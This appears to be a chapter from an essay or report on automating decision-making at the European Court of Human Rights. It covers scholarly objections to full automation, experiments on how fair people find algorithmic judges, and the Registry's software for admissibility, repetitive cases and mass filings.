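Nobody appears to have defended full automation for a human rights court. The closest to an endorsement is *Computer algorithm predicts most Strasbourg judgments* (English, 2017), a blog post about a program that predicted the Court's rulings. English expected such tools to provide every service up to "final adjudication" and asked "Why not?", but did not develop the argument. Nikolaos Aletras, who led the study behind the program, said that the researchers did not see artificial intelligence replacing judges or lawyers (University of Pennsylvania, *AI Predicts Human Rights Trial Outcomes, According to Penn, UCL, Sheffield Study*). In 2021 Robert Spano, then President of the Court, announced that the Court was looking into algorithmic decision-making, but he wanted the technology to help with new applications (Fikfak, 2021, *What Future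 for Human Rights?*).

### Fikfak and Helfer's case against full automation

Fikfak and Helfer have written the most detailed argument about human rights courts. In *AI and Courts* (2026), they accept that software has benefits, such as faster sorting of cases and more time for judges and staff to do complex work. But in their Verfassungsblog article they conclude that full automation of decisions is "never appropriate". They start from four features that distinguish human rights courts from ordinary national courts.

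Human rights courts and committees are a last resort. A complaint reaches them after national authorities have failed to prevent or remedy a violation, so Fikfak and Helfer infer that these bodies have a responsibility to examine each claim carefully. Their decisions are also final, with rare exceptions, so a mistake will usually go uncorrected. Both features make a wrong rejection more serious, but this is equally true whether a human or a program was careless. A court could also address finality by allowing applicants to ask for a review. In the abstract of their longer article, published on the Oxford University events site OxTalks, Fikfak and Helfer raise the question of revisiting finality where software has assisted a decision.

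The decisions also have effects across borders, because other states and international bodies treat them as persuasive authority. This is a good reason for caution about automating judgments on the merits. The concern is much weaker for a single judge's rejection, which the Court does not publish and other courts do not cite.

The fourth feature is evolving interpretation. Human rights courts have used the living-instrument approach to expand protection over time. Fikfak and Helfer argue that this approach conflicts with the "status quo bias" of software that learns from past rulings and so tends to repeat them.

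They then ask whether each tool preserves what they consider essential to human judging: discretion, agency, dignity, fairness and individualised justice, which means deciding each case on its own facts. A semi-automated tool can pass this test, but a fully automated one fails, however well it performs. For the six functions described earlier, the results are as follows:

| Function | Fikfak and Helfer's view |
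|---|---|
| Content capture | Strong support |
| If-then calculations | Strong support for simple registration decisions such as time limits, as recommendations to a human |
| Decision trees and suggested precedents | Possible, if the benefits outweigh the risk of bias |
| Summarisation and translation | Possible, on the same condition |
| Similarity clustering | Strong support in the blog article; possible, on the same condition, in the abstract |
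| Prediction of violations | Opposition, even if a human makes the final decision |

They also support software that assigns complaints to staff by expertise, and straightforward recommendations on inadmissibility and damages. The two texts differ on clustering, perhaps because grouping complaints for a lawyer is harmless unless a complaint's group determines its outcome.

Inadmissibility and prediction are harder to separate than they appear in the table. If a program recommends rejecting Andrei's complaint as manifestly ill-founded, it is in effect predicting that the Court would find no violation. Fikfak and Helfer endorse "straightforward" recommendations, which probably don't include such cases, but for many complaints nobody knows whether the answer is straightforward until someone has read the file.

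Their test also assumes that discretion is valuable, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) helps explain when it is. The paper reports evidence that judges may act somewhat like simple algorithms, but argues that individualised decisions are particularly needed where morally relevant information is not readily available to train a program. It adds that people may also regard human decisions as morally superior or more legitimate.

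The first reason applies less to Strasbourg than to a criminal court. A trial judge sees the defendant and hears the witnesses, but a Strasbourg judge usually has only the papers, which a program could read too. The judge would have an advantage only in noticing that an unusual fact matters although it made no difference in any earlier case, and that requires somebody to read the page it appears on. The second reason does not depend on information, so it would justify a human judge even if the program noticed everything.

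### Objections that better software could remove

Some objections concern faults that engineers could in principle fix. One is that programs make mistakes on a large scale. Langford mentions an example from Alston's report on welfare systems, in which Australia automatically issued half a million flawed debt notices to people on benefits. Peluso Lopes argues that this kind of risk makes biased software worse than biased judges. A judge who distrusts prisoners harms only the applicants in that judge's own cases, but a program with the same fault would harm prisoners from all 46 states.

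The best reply is that a court can also correct errors on a large scale. Alston cited 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario's welfare software, which affected US$101 million in payments. Langford struggled to find the same problem in later audit reports and wondered whether the government had fixed it. The Strasbourg Court could run a corrected program on every file that the faulty version had rejected, whereas it cannot ask a retired judge to decide 600 cases again. But somebody has to discover the fault first. The Australian notices told people that they owed money, which gave them a strong reason to object. An applicant whose complaint the Court has finally rejected cannot raise the mistake on appeal.

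A program can also learn prejudice from past decisions. Buckland imagines an asylum tool trained on rulings by judges biased against Chadians. It would reject Chadians whose claims should have succeeded, and its decisions would then be used to train the next version. He doubts that developers can easily remove the bias from the data, because checking it is expensive and the people who check it have prejudices of their own. Even so, this is an objection to bad training data, and it would not apply to a program without the bias.

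Opaque reasoning may also be fixable. A court that must explain its decisions cannot use a program whose workings nobody understands, and the problem is worse when a company claims trade secrets. Defenders reply that judges do not always reveal their real reasons either. Chen and colleagues quote the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, who think that algorithms offer "far greater" visibility into what drives a decision. An investigator could change one fact in Andrei's file, run the program again and see whether the answer changes, but could not run the same test on a judge who already knew the case.

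This reply works best for simple programs. With a large neural network, the investigator could learn that removing the medical report changed the result, but not why. The Court could require a simpler program, which would perhaps be less accurate, or use the complex one only to find files that deserve a closer look. An honest explanation also has to be useful to the person who receives it. If the program rejected Andrei's complaint because it resembled 900 others that had failed, telling him so would be accurate but would not tell him what was wrong with his argument.

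Langford mentions a fourth worry, that some parties may learn to manipulate an automated judge. Governments would have a large advantage in human rights cases, because a government may defend hundreds of them and could work out which phrases lead the program to reject a complaint, while an applicant usually brings one case and has no chance to experiment. Software could help applicants too, and Langford gives the example of JustBot, which helps people complain to the Strasbourg Court and may spare them a summary rejection. Better design would reduce the problem, but governments would still have more practice than applicants, as they do with human judges.

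### Objections to a perfectly accurate program

Even if engineers fixed all these faults, it is not obvious what it would mean for a program to give the right answer in a human rights case. A developer can measure how often a program reproduces past rulings, but the European Court of Human Rights sometimes departs from them on purpose. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), it held that five interrogation techniques, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading treatment but not torture. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), a case about beatings in police custody, it said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment could count as torture in future, and it found that Mr Selmouni had been tortured. A program fitted closely to the older rulings would have been unlikely to raise the standard in this way.

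There are good replies to the claim that such a program would stop the law from developing. Most complaints do not require new law, and the Court wants single judges and committees to follow precedent when they apply settled rulings. Human judges also follow precedent most of the time. The Court could therefore reserve unusual cases for a Chamber and retrain the program after each important judgment. A commenter on English's post suggested much the same division, arguing that precedent should make most judgments predictable and that humans are needed for exceptional cases.

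Exceptional cases are hard to recognise. A complaint that could change the law may look much like earlier complaints that failed. A program trained on those failures would rate it as hopeless, and no Chamber would see it. This makes status quo bias most dangerous at the admissibility stage, where the program would seem to be doing only routine work.

A language model has no mandate to reinterpret the Convention, even if its arguments are excellent. A new interpretation imposes duties on 46 states, and those states gave the power to interpret the Convention to judges elected by the Parliamentary Assembly. Better software might also overcome the problem of models simply repeating what past judges decided, since a court can ask a model to argue for a new interpretation. But greater accuracy would not give the model the authority to adopt that interpretation.

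Another objection is that automated decisions may fail to respect people's dignity. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, thought that the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments distinguishes adjudication. If a program cannot respond to reasons, it might reach the right result without having heard anyone in this sense. Lefley's *AI in the Courtroom* proposes that human dignity, which it takes to include protection from dehumanisation, should guide the interpretation of Article 6.

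Peluso Lopes connects this idea with the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people judge procedures by whether they can present their side, whether they feel the authority is trying to be fair to them, whether they are treated as full members of society, and whether they receive the same treatment as others. A program might treat people more consistently than a judge does, but it could hardly make them feel that it is trying to be fair, because it has no motives.

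The best reply is that Andrei receives little of this now. He never meets the judge who rejects his complaint, the judge has probably not read his whole file, and the decision gives standardised reasons. A program that processed all thirty pages would at least have taken the beating into account. Chen and colleagues doubted that machines understood language, and cited a 2017 experiment in which ungrammatical distracting text cut the accuracy of some reading systems from over 75% to 7%. Language models have improved so much since then that this evidence is out of date.

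The remaining objection is that when someone says state officials beat him, another person should answer him. This is a moral premise, and measuring a program's performance can't prove or refute it. People who accept it can still let a program count the days since the last national decision to check whether an application is late, because a missed deadline has no bearing on whether the applicant is telling the truth. They have more reason to object if the program decides that his account shows no violation. They also have to weigh the premise against delay, because making him wait six years for a human answer may also show him little respect.

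Accountability depends partly on how the system is designed. A judge takes responsibility for a decision, can face questions from colleagues, and in an extreme case can lose office. Nobody can hold a program responsible in this way, but the people who approved it could answer for it. They could also test it on thousands of old files before using it, which they cannot do with a newly elected judge. A single judge's accountability to Andrei is already limited, because Andrei cannot appeal the decision.

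But responsibility for a program differs from responsibility for a decision. The Court's President could explain why the judges adopted the program, how often it had erred in tests and who had checked it. If Andrei asked who had considered his complaint and found it unconvincing, the President would have to say that nobody had. Andrei would have less reason to ask if the program were more accurate, but there would still be nobody who had considered his complaint.

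### Experiments on perceived fairness

Some of these objections depend on how people react to automated judges, which researchers have tested. Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in September 2020 with 1,710 people selected to reflect the US population. Each participant read one of three stories in which a man called John Smith lost his case. He was seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, asking for bail on a drugs charge, or awaiting sentence for manslaughter.

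The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. They described both the humans and the algorithms as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.297 points and an understandable decision by 0.305.

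The researchers found no clear sign that the gap depended on what was at stake. Participants rated the algorithm lower by about as much for the camera as for the prison sentence, although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. In an exploratory analysis, the gap seemed to result more from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it could not understand John or let him speak. This counts somewhat against the dignity argument, at least as an account of what ordinary people care about.

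Chen and colleagues conclude that better procedures can offset the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges. Participants rated an algorithm that held a hearing about as highly as a human who did not. This comparison is especially relevant to the Strasbourg court, which seldom holds hearings. If the court let applicants speak to an algorithm, they might consider the procedure no less fair than the present one. But human judges could also hold more hearings, which would remove the algorithm's advantage.

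Giving reasons can have a similar effect. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 people in Germany with three official decisions. One concerned an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg to be near his sister, and the others were about daycare and university places. Participants learned that either a human or an automated system had decided. They received no reasons, only a reference to the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or one of two explanations specific to the person. One explained why the person had received that result, and the other explained what would have had to be different for the result to change.

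Reasons specific to the person made both kinds of decision seem fairer. They helped the automated decisions more, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two. If applicants to human rights courts reacted similarly, standardised reasons would be a poor choice for an automated court, even though they are the easiest for software to produce. However, the decisions in these stories were made by officials, and people may expect more from a court.

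*Ruled by robots* (2024) reports that over 60% of participants in an online experiment on redistributing money chose an algorithm over a human to decide, although concern about human bias did not explain their choice. Yet they viewed human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they gained and on their own ideas of fairness. The decision-maker people choose in advance may therefore not predict well how they will feel about the outcome.

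The most recent of these studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), adds a human reviewer. It reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using stories about sentencing, bail and arbitration. In the stories, either a human or an algorithm decided alone, or a human made the final decision after consulting the algorithm's recommendation. The human's review was either thorough or brief, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement of a talk on the research in the Dutch law journal NJB.

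Participants again considered the algorithm on its own less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the difference overall, even when the reviewer did very little. Human review also eliminated it among White and conservative participants, but only reduced it among Black liberals.

Such results can help a court predict whether people will accept its procedures. As Peluso Lopes explains, people are more willing to accept and obey a decision if they think the procedure was fair, even if they lose. *Fair governance with humans and machines* also treats people's perceptions as relevant to how governments ought to decide. But none of these experiments included applicants to a human rights court or the government officials who carry out its judgments. A participant who reads about a stranger's camera has much less at stake than Andrei, and a government may comply for reasons largely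 unrelated to whether the procedure felt fair.

Ratings also cannot show that a procedure is fair. Participants in the 2026 experiments knew only what was in the stories, and could not check whether the algorithm had overlooked something or whether the reviewer would have noticed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human supervision makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate. If people react to the Strasbourg Court in the same way, it could keep the public's trust by having a judge glance at each proposed rejection, even though this would not help an applicant whose file the program had misread.

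## Registering complaints and rejecting inadmissible ones

Most complaints to the European Court of Human Rights end before the government concerned has to answer them. According to its annual report, the Court decided 38,573 applications in 2025, only 7,011 of them by judgment. Software could save a great deal of time at these early stages, but mistakes are also hardest to discover there.

### What an application must contain

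The European Court of Human Rights' *Rule 47* (2024) lists the requirements for an application. Applicants must use the Court's own form, identify themselves and the state they are complaining about, and attach copies of the national decisions. They must also state, concisely and legibly, the facts, the alleged violations and how they have met the admissibility conditions. If a lawyer represents an applicant, both must sign the authority section of the form, normally with original signatures. Applicants can add up to 20 pages, but the form alone must be enough for the Court to understand what the case is about.

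The European Court of Human Rights applies these requirements strictly. Its practice direction *Institution of proceedings* (2003, last amended in 2022) does not allow applicants to write "see attached" instead of stating the facts on the form. A separate power of attorney does not replace the form's authority section. Applicants who cannot obtain a document must explain why, if possible with evidence such as an authority's written refusal. Having to finish the form quickly does not excuse a missing signature.

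A program could check much of this, for example whether a box is empty or an attachment is missing. But Rule 47 has exceptions. The Court can still examine an incomplete application if the applicant adequately explains why it is incomplete, if the case concerns a request for an urgent interim measure, or if the Court decides to examine it anyway. Suppose Andrei's prison cancelled his lawyer's last visit, so the lawyer posted the form without Andrei's signature. A program could detect the missing signature, but a person would have to read the lawyer's explanation and decide whether to accept it.

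An omission does not always end the case. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A with President Guyomar and Registrar Tsirli*, a live session in early 2026, the Registrar, Marialena Tsirli, said that applicants may get a short deadline to supply what is missing. She advised them not to apply at the last moment, because the four-month limit will probably have expired by the time they correct the mistake. Under Rule 47, the date of an application is the postmark date on a form that meets the requirements, although the Court can choose another date if it finds that justified. Posting an incomplete form within the four months therefore does not normally meet the time limit.

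### From the lawyer's entries to the final letter

If the Registry lawyer responsible for a file considers the complaint clearly inadmissible, they use the single-judge module to draft the rejection. Ryngielewicz told the Council of Europe meeting that lawyers can, in exceptional cases, add case-specific reasons to the module's standard grounds. In Andrei's case, a lawyer might enter one ground for the overcrowding and another for the beating, and the draft would contain both.

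Workflow software sends the draft for checking and validation, and then to the judge. Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025), judges serve as single judges for twelve months at a time, alongside their other duties. Mattias Guyomar, the Court's President and a former single judge for complaints against Ukraine, said in the live session that the judge checks the Registry's proposal before deciding whether to follow it. How well the procedure protects applicants depends mainly on how closely people check the drafts.

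Once the judge has decided, the software generates the decision and a covering letter in the applicant's language. In the letter, the Registry explains that no appeal is possible and that it will not translate the decision, which is in English or French. Andrei might therefore need a translator to find out why he lost. Guyomar defended the standardised reasons as a compromise between efficiency and transparency. The member states asked for fuller reasons in 2015, but he argued that writing more in hopeless cases would take judges away from cases that deserve their time.

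The Court issued 22,210 inadmissibility decisions under this procedure in 2024, and applicants waited three to six months on average after registration. The 2025 figure of 27,488 single-judge decisions is not directly comparable, because it includes applications struck out for other reasons. The number of complaints waiting for a single judge rose during 2025 from 4,400 to 5,850, which is about two and a half months' work at that year's pace. Ryngielewicz credited the procedure and its software with clearing the inadmissible complaints that had been pending since before 2011. It is hard to tell how much the software contributed, because the Court had also begun using one judge instead of three for these decisions.

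### The routing platform and the online form

The Registry has completed the first two phases of the Case Processing Gateway, its planned routing platform. These phases cover inadmissible and repetitive complaints. In the third phase, it is building an interface for notifying governments of well-founded complaints. Ryngielewicz said that the platform would also reuse its routing data almost automatically to prepare draft decisions.

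Using the same data throughout saves work, but it also carries early mistakes forward. If someone registered Andrei's complaint as being only about prison conditions, the later documents would all match the wrong label, so nobody reading them would have a reason to go back to the form.

Routing a complaint is less final than rejecting it, but a mistake can still be serious. The Registry lawyer loses some time if the platform sends a hopeless complaint to a Chamber, but if it sends an arguable one to a single judge with a proposed rejection, the applicant can lose the case as soon as the judge approves the rejection.

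The online application form will supply data to this system. Tsirli said the Registry would test a prototype internally in the second half of 2026, then ask bar associations and non-governmental organisations to try it, and launch the first version in 2027. This version will closely resemble the paper form. CCBE (2024), the association of European bars, had already sent the Court a list of practical problems with the paper form, hoping the online form would solve some of them.

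The Registry plans to gradually introduce artificial intelligence to summarise, translate and classify applications, convert names from Cyrillic to Latin letters, run security checks and help applicants fill in the form correctly.

Tsirli also said that applicants would not be able to submit the form unless they had met all the requirements of Rule 47. Most would benefit, since they would learn about a missing page immediately and could fix it before the four-month deadline. But this would also be a fully automated refusal, and it would be harder to notice than the closure of a file, because the Court counts the files it closes but would have no file for an application that someone could not submit.

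The form would also need to allow for the exceptions in Rule 47. If the prosecutor refuses to give Andrei a copy of the decision not to investigate, Andrei may explain this and ask the Court to accept his application without it. He could not do so if the form could only be submitted with the attachment. The designers could solve this by adding a box for explanations, provided that applications with the box filled in went through to a member of the Registry.

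Some applicants will not be able to use an online form. Laurent Pettiti, a Paris lawyer who represents the French bars in Brussels, told the Council of Europe meeting that digital tools should never become a condition of access that penalises vulnerable people or lawyers with fewer technical resources. Since October 2022, people have been able to request interim measures through a website, which Ryngielewicz described as a full-scale test for the application form. In 2024 the Court received 1,104 of its 1,630 requests through the website. The figures do not show why the other third came by a different route, but they suggest the Court should keep accepting paper, especially from prisoners.

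### Admissibility conditions by the judgment they require

When the Court first considered algorithms for new applications in 2021, Fikfak asked how far it would go. It might use them only to record details about the applicant, or also to reject late and incomplete applications, or even to assess whether allegations were credible. The admissibility conditions differ in a similar way, as four examples illustrate:

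| Condition | What a program can establish | What requires judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Whether the box is empty | Whether the applicant had a good reason |
| Four-month time limit | The number of days between two dates | Which event started the period |
| Exhaustion of domestic remedies | Whether the file contains a decision by the highest court | Whether the applicant raised the complaint there, and whether the remedy could have worked |
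| Not manifestly ill-founded | Which past complaints look similar | Whether the facts could amount to a violation |

After the signature, the time limit seems the easiest requirement to check automatically. Suppose Andrei's lawyer received the final national decision on 3 March 2026. The period starts the next day and ends four calendar months later, on 3 July. The program would recommend rejection if the postmark was later than 3 July. Andrei posted his form on 2 July, so he is in time.

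The Court applies this rule with little flexibility. In *Sabri Güneş v. Turkey* (2012), the Grand Chamber rejected an application sent on a Monday because the period, which was then six months, had ended on the Sunday. A Chamber had earlier accepted the same application, so the judges had disagreed about how to count the days. The Grand Chamber's ruling settled the point, and a program could now apply it consistently.

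The program would still need the right starting date. Suppose the national court dated its decision 20 February, but Andrei's lawyer received it on 3 March. A program that counted from the date on the decision would calculate a deadline of 20 June and recommend rejecting the application as twelve days late. Or the postal records might show delivery on 24 February, while the lawyer insists that a neighbour signed for the letter and handed it over a week later. Somebody would then have to decide which account to believe, and more accurate counting would not settle that.

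Ineffective remedies cause a more basic problem, because the program cannot calculate the deadline until someone has decided whether a remedy was effective, which is a legal question. Suppose instead that an appeal court rejected Andrei's claim on 15 September 2025, and that he then asked the supreme court to reopen the case under a discretionary procedure. The supreme court refused, and he learned of this on 3 March. If the Strasbourg Court considers the procedure an effective remedy, his application is in time. If not, the four months ended on 15 January, more than five months before he posted the form. If Andrei had no effective remedy for the overcrowding at all, the period would normally start only when he left the cell.

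A cautious program could calculate a deadline from every plausible starting date in the file. It would recommend rejection only if the application missed every deadline, and would otherwise pass the file to a lawyer without a recommendation. This would deal with many simple cases, although the program could still miss a date that isn't in the documents.

Checking whether an applicant has exhausted domestic remedies requires more knowledge of national law, which can change while a case is waiting. In *Köksal v. Turkey* (2017), the Court rejected the complaint of a teacher dismissed under emergency powers because he had not used a commission that Turkey created to review such dismissals after he applied to Strasbourg. A program that checked only the remedies available on the date of his application would have let the complaint through. If it had later been changed to send everyone to the commission,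 it would have wrongly rejected any complaint the commission could not review.

The condition that a complaint must not be manifestly ill-founded requires the most judgment, despite the word "manifestly", because the Court also uses it to reject complaints only after carefully examining the facts and the law. In Andrei's case, a program could check whether he had attached a medical report about his injuries. If he had not, it might treat his account of the beating as unsupported. But the prison doctor may have refused to examine him, and then the missing report could support his complaint that the authorities failed to investigate.

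Fikfak told the Council of Europe meeting that courts should not use artificial intelligence to decide whether a claim is manifestly ill-founded or sufficiently substantiated. She and Helfer do accept AI recommendations on straightforward admissibility questions. The examples here suggest drawing that distinction case by case, because the same time limit can be simple to apply in one case and depend on a difficult legal question in another.

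### Wrong rejections and wrong admissions

Wrongly rejecting a complaint is harder to correct than wrongly letting one through. If the Registry lets a hopeless complaint through, a lawyer, a committee or a Chamber can still find it inadmissible later, so the main loss is time. If a single judge rejects an arguable complaint, the government never sees it and the applicant cannot appeal.

The usual measure of a program's accuracy does not show this difference. Suppose that the Court receives 30,000 complaints, of which 3,000 are arguable. A tool finds 95% of the arguable complaints but wrongly rejects the other 150. It also correctly rejects 90% of the 27,000 hopeless ones. It is therefore right about 2,850 + 24,300 = 27,150 complaints, an accuracy of 90.5%. A program that rejected every complaint would have an accuracy of 90%, although it would wrongly reject all 3,000 arguable ones.

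A safer tool could even appear less accurate. Suppose the developers adjust the program so that it finds 99% of the arguable complaints but rejects only 60% of the hopeless ones. It would then wrongly reject 30 arguable complaints instead of 150, but its accuracy would drop to about 64%. It would still spare lawyers from reading 16,230 files in full, if the Court accepted those 30 errors.

How cautious the program should be depends on how much worse it is to reject an arguable complaint than to make a lawyer read a hopeless one. Suppose the judges consider it 99 times as bad. If the probability that a complaint is arguable is *p*, the expected harm is 99*p* from rejecting it and 1 − *p* from reading it, so rejecting it is better only if *p* is below 1%. Engineers can estimate *p*, but they can't derive the figure of 99 from the data, so the judges would have to choose it and defend it to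 applicants.

The estimate of *p* may be unreliable, because developers would probably train the program on past decisions and treat every past rejection as correct. If single judges had wrongly rejected some complaints, those errors would remain in the records, and a program that repeated them would be scored as correct. To check for such errors, the Court would need experienced lawyers to read a sample of rejected complaints without being told the outcome.

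The same exercise would show how many arguable complaints the present procedure loses, which is the comparison Langford asks for. Even if the tool alone lost fewer, lawyers who read the files it marked for rejection could recover some of the 150, so the Court should also test the tool with a lawyer reviewing those files.

### Mass filings

Automatic sorting is especially attractive when very large groups of complaints are similar. The most extreme example began in France in 2021, when Guillaume Zambrano, a university lecturer, campaigned against the country's Covid-19 health pass. His website had a form that generated a nearly identical application for each person who filled it in, and the Court received almost 18,000 of these applications. Bakırcı told the Council of Europe meeting that the campaign openly aimed to overload the Court as well as to challenge the pass.

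The Registry set many of the applications aside, rather than processing them one by one, while the judges decided Zambrano's own case. In *Zambrano v. France* (2021), they declared it inadmissible, partly because he had abused the right to apply. Most of the other applicants never sent a valid application under Rule 47, so the Registry never formally registered their complaints.

Bakırcı took this as proof that they had not really been seeking judicial protection. That may be true of many, but others may have given up because Zambrano had lost, or because they did not understand what else they had to send. The Court avoided thousands of repetitive decisions, but it never found out whether any of the 18,000 had a better case than Zambrano, such as a medical reason for refusing vaccination.

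The President of the Court set out this approach in a practice direction of August 2022. It allows the Registrar, under the President's supervision, to suspend the registration of repetitive applications until judges have indicated how to handle them. Software could help by finding similar applications, and a suspension is easier to reverse than a rejection. But applicants in a suspended group have to wait for a ruling in someone else's case, so a program that puts a complaint in the wrong group can delay it for a long time.

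It is also hard to tell from similar wording whether complaints are genuine. Dismissed civil servants in Türkiye have sent thousands of complaints with much the same content, because the same thing happened to all of them. A program that compared texts might rate these as repetitive as the French ones. The judges concluded that Zambrano had abused the right to apply because of his aims, which were clear from his public campaign rather than from the similarity of the forms.

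The Court requires applicants in the Turkish dismissal cases to complete the form electronically and add a standard cover page with a QR code, which helps the Registry to register and categorise complaints quickly. Applicants do some of the data entry themselves, and nobody has to guess from the text which group a complaint belongs to. Correspondence has also moved to the Court's online platform. The Court has warned that it may delay or refuse to examine applications that do not meet these requirements. Someone without a computer or a lawyer could lose a good case because of a missing or faulty cover page, so the Registry needs to explain the requirements fully and allow extra time.

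### Whether closing an incomplete file is clerical work

If a program closed files that did not comply with Rule 47, the Court could argue that this was clerical work because the program would not be assessing whether anyone had violated the applicant's rights. The requirements are public, and two careful people would usually agree about whether a page was missing. Closing the file would also not decide the complaint, since the applicant could send a complete form if there was still time.

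But after the four months, a new form normally comes too late, so the closure is final in practice. When the Court tightened Rule 47 in January 2014, it announced itself that the changes would determine whether an application was "rejected or allocated to a judicial formation" (European Court of Human Rights, 2014). Applying the Rule's exceptions also requires someone to assess the applicant's explanation, which is more than clerical work.

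Calling it clerical also has the odd result that a serious complaint can get less scrutiny than a hopeless one. If Andrei sent a serious complaint without a signature, he could lose it without a judge knowing it existed, whereas a judge would have to approve the rejection of a hopeless complaint on a complete form, and Andrei would receive reasons.

An automatic letter returning the form does little harm if the applicant still has plenty of time to apply again and has not explained the omission. It may even help, because it arrives sooner. If the time limit has passed or is close, or the applicant has explained the omission, closing the file is a decision about whether the Court will hear the case, and a member of the Registry should make it.

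If a person spent five minutes checking each of the roughly 7,700 files that the Registry closed under Rule 47 in 2025, this safeguard would take about 640 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job.

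## Repetitive cases and compensation

Suppose Andrei complains only about his cell. The Registry lawyer thinks he has a good case, so it does not go to a single-judge formation. The Court has already ruled many times on overcrowded cells in his country, and thousands of other prisoners have sent similar complaints. In cases like these, software groups the files, works out the compensation and writes most of the judgment.

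### Pilot and leading judgments

A complaint is repetitive if the Court has already answered the legal question it raises. The Court usually does this in a leading judgment, where it picks one or more representative cases from a larger group and sets out principles for the rest. In a pilot judgment, the Court also uses Article 46 of the Convention to tell the government what general measures would solve the underlying problem. *Addressing Systemic Human Rights Violations at the European Court of Human Rights* (Sundholm, 2021) reports that the Court introduced the pilot procedure in 2004 after noticing that repetitive applications accounted for over half of its judgments.

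The first pilot judgment, *Broniowski v. Poland*, concerned a man whose family had lost property when Poland's eastern border moved after the Second World War. Nearly 80,000 people had similar claims. Poland passed a compensation law the following year, and the Court could then close the other cases. Bakırcı told the Council of Europe meeting that the Court had adopted more than 50 pilot judgments, but that their success depended on the state's willingness to act. He counted 18 member states with pending complaints about poor detention conditions and 22 with complaints about slow court proceedings.

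If the state does not solve the problem, the pilot or leading judgment becomes a model for deciding the other applicants' cases. Article 28 of the Convention allows a committee of three judges to declare a complaint admissible and rule on the merits at the same time if they are unanimous and the case law is well established. According to Ryngielewicz, case law is well established when a Chamber has consistently applied it, although a single leading judgment can be enough, especially one from the Grand Chamber.

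A committee's judgment is final immediately, and neither party can request a referral to the Grand Chamber. If the Registry groups an unusual complaint with repetitive cases instead of sending it to a Chamber, the applicant loses the chance of further review, and three judges decide the case rather than seven.

### The fast-track module step by step

The Registry has a fast-track procedure for these cases, with a separate software module for each type of complaint. Since 2015, its "one in, one out" policy has allowed it to deal with new repetitive cases before older ones of the same type. In its strategy paper *Court that matters*, the European Court of Human Rights also promised more standardisation and shorter draft judgments for cases that raise no important issue.

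The procedure begins when the lawyer who sorts new cases concludes that Andrei's application raises a settled question. The lawyer chooses the module and enters the prison, the dates, the space per prisoner, and problems such as cigarette smoke or a lack of hot water. The lawyer also records which complaints the government should answer and which the Court should reject. Ryngielewicz said most of the work has to be done at this point.

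The software then groups the file with similar ones and sends it through a fixed series of steps. It calculates a sum for a friendly settlement and generates letters to both sides, with the declarations they would sign. The Registry has told all governments that they need not submit observations in these cases unless they dispute the applicant's account of the facts.

If Andrei and the government both sign, the module generates a decision closing the case. If he refuses the offer, the government can make a unilateral declaration admitting the violation and promising to pay. The Court can close the case on that basis even if he objects. Otherwise, the module drafts a judgment with an award, and the committee adopts it. The module can also generate a decision closing the case if Andrei withdraws his complaint or stops answering letters.

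In 2024 the Registry used its modules for 10,412 judgments and decisions and notified governments of 4,579 applications. The first figure probably counts applications rather than separate documents, since one committee judgment often covers many applications. The Registry now has 205 modules, which cover every article of the Convention. A case now takes about a year between the notice to the government and the final decision or judgment.

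Both sides can correct mistakes during the process, which is an advantage over the single-judge procedure. If the lawyer has entered five months instead of eight, Andrei may notice that the offer seems low. But he would need to know how the module calculated the sum, and an unrepresented prisoner may sign without questioning the offer.

### Similarity clustering

Grouping similar complaints, which Fikfak and Helfer support, can make decisions faster and more consistent. The Registry's modules appear to use a simple method based on what the lawyer has entered, grouping two files if they have the same type of complaint against the same state. The Registry can also use the resulting database to notify a government of all the complaints about one prison or local authority, which makes it easier to see where the problem is.

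Machine learning could group complaints without a lawyer labelling them first. A program would typically convert each text into a long list of numbers and group texts with similar lists. This could save time when thousands of complaints arrive at once, but similar texts do not always describe similar facts. In one recent Ukrainian judgment, the same lawyer represented six of the 15 applicants. If he used the same wording for all six, a program might group their complaints because of that wording rather than the prison conditions. If two prisoners from the same cell wrote their own complaints, the program could put those complaints in different groups.

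Both methods can hide an unusual fact, such as two pages about a beating in a file with 28 pages about a cell. Clustering would be safest if it were used to group similar files for a lawyer, who would then look for what is different about each one.

### The shortened procedure for Russian cases

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, but the Court still decides complaints about events up to 16 September of that year. Russia no longer takes part in the proceedings, and post to and from the country has been interrupted. Since March 2023 the Court has therefore used a shortened procedure for complaints against Russia that raise settled questions.

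The Registry publishes the subject of the case and a statement of the facts on HUDOC, the Court's public case-law database, instead of sending letters to the two sides. Neither side submits observations. The Registry later publishes the judgment on HUDOC too, which counts as notifying both sides. It explained the procedure to applicants on the Court's website in four languages, including Russian, and to the Russian government through its secure site. The Court has issued more than 10,000 judgments and decisions this way.

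These judgments look much like the others. In a case about the transport of prisoners, the European Court of Human Rights (2023) listed the applicants' details in a table with a column for the means of transport. But the procedure lacks the check the parties normally provide. A wrong date in the table may go unnoticed, since the government ignores the case and a prisoner without internet access cannot read the table.

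This procedure would be hard to defend for a state that still cooperates with the Court. For Russia, the alternative was probably to leave thousands of people without any ruling. Compensation matters less than usual in these cases because Russia passed a law in 2022 against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March of that year, so applicants mainly receive an official finding that Russia violated their rights.

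### Calculating an award for poor detention conditions

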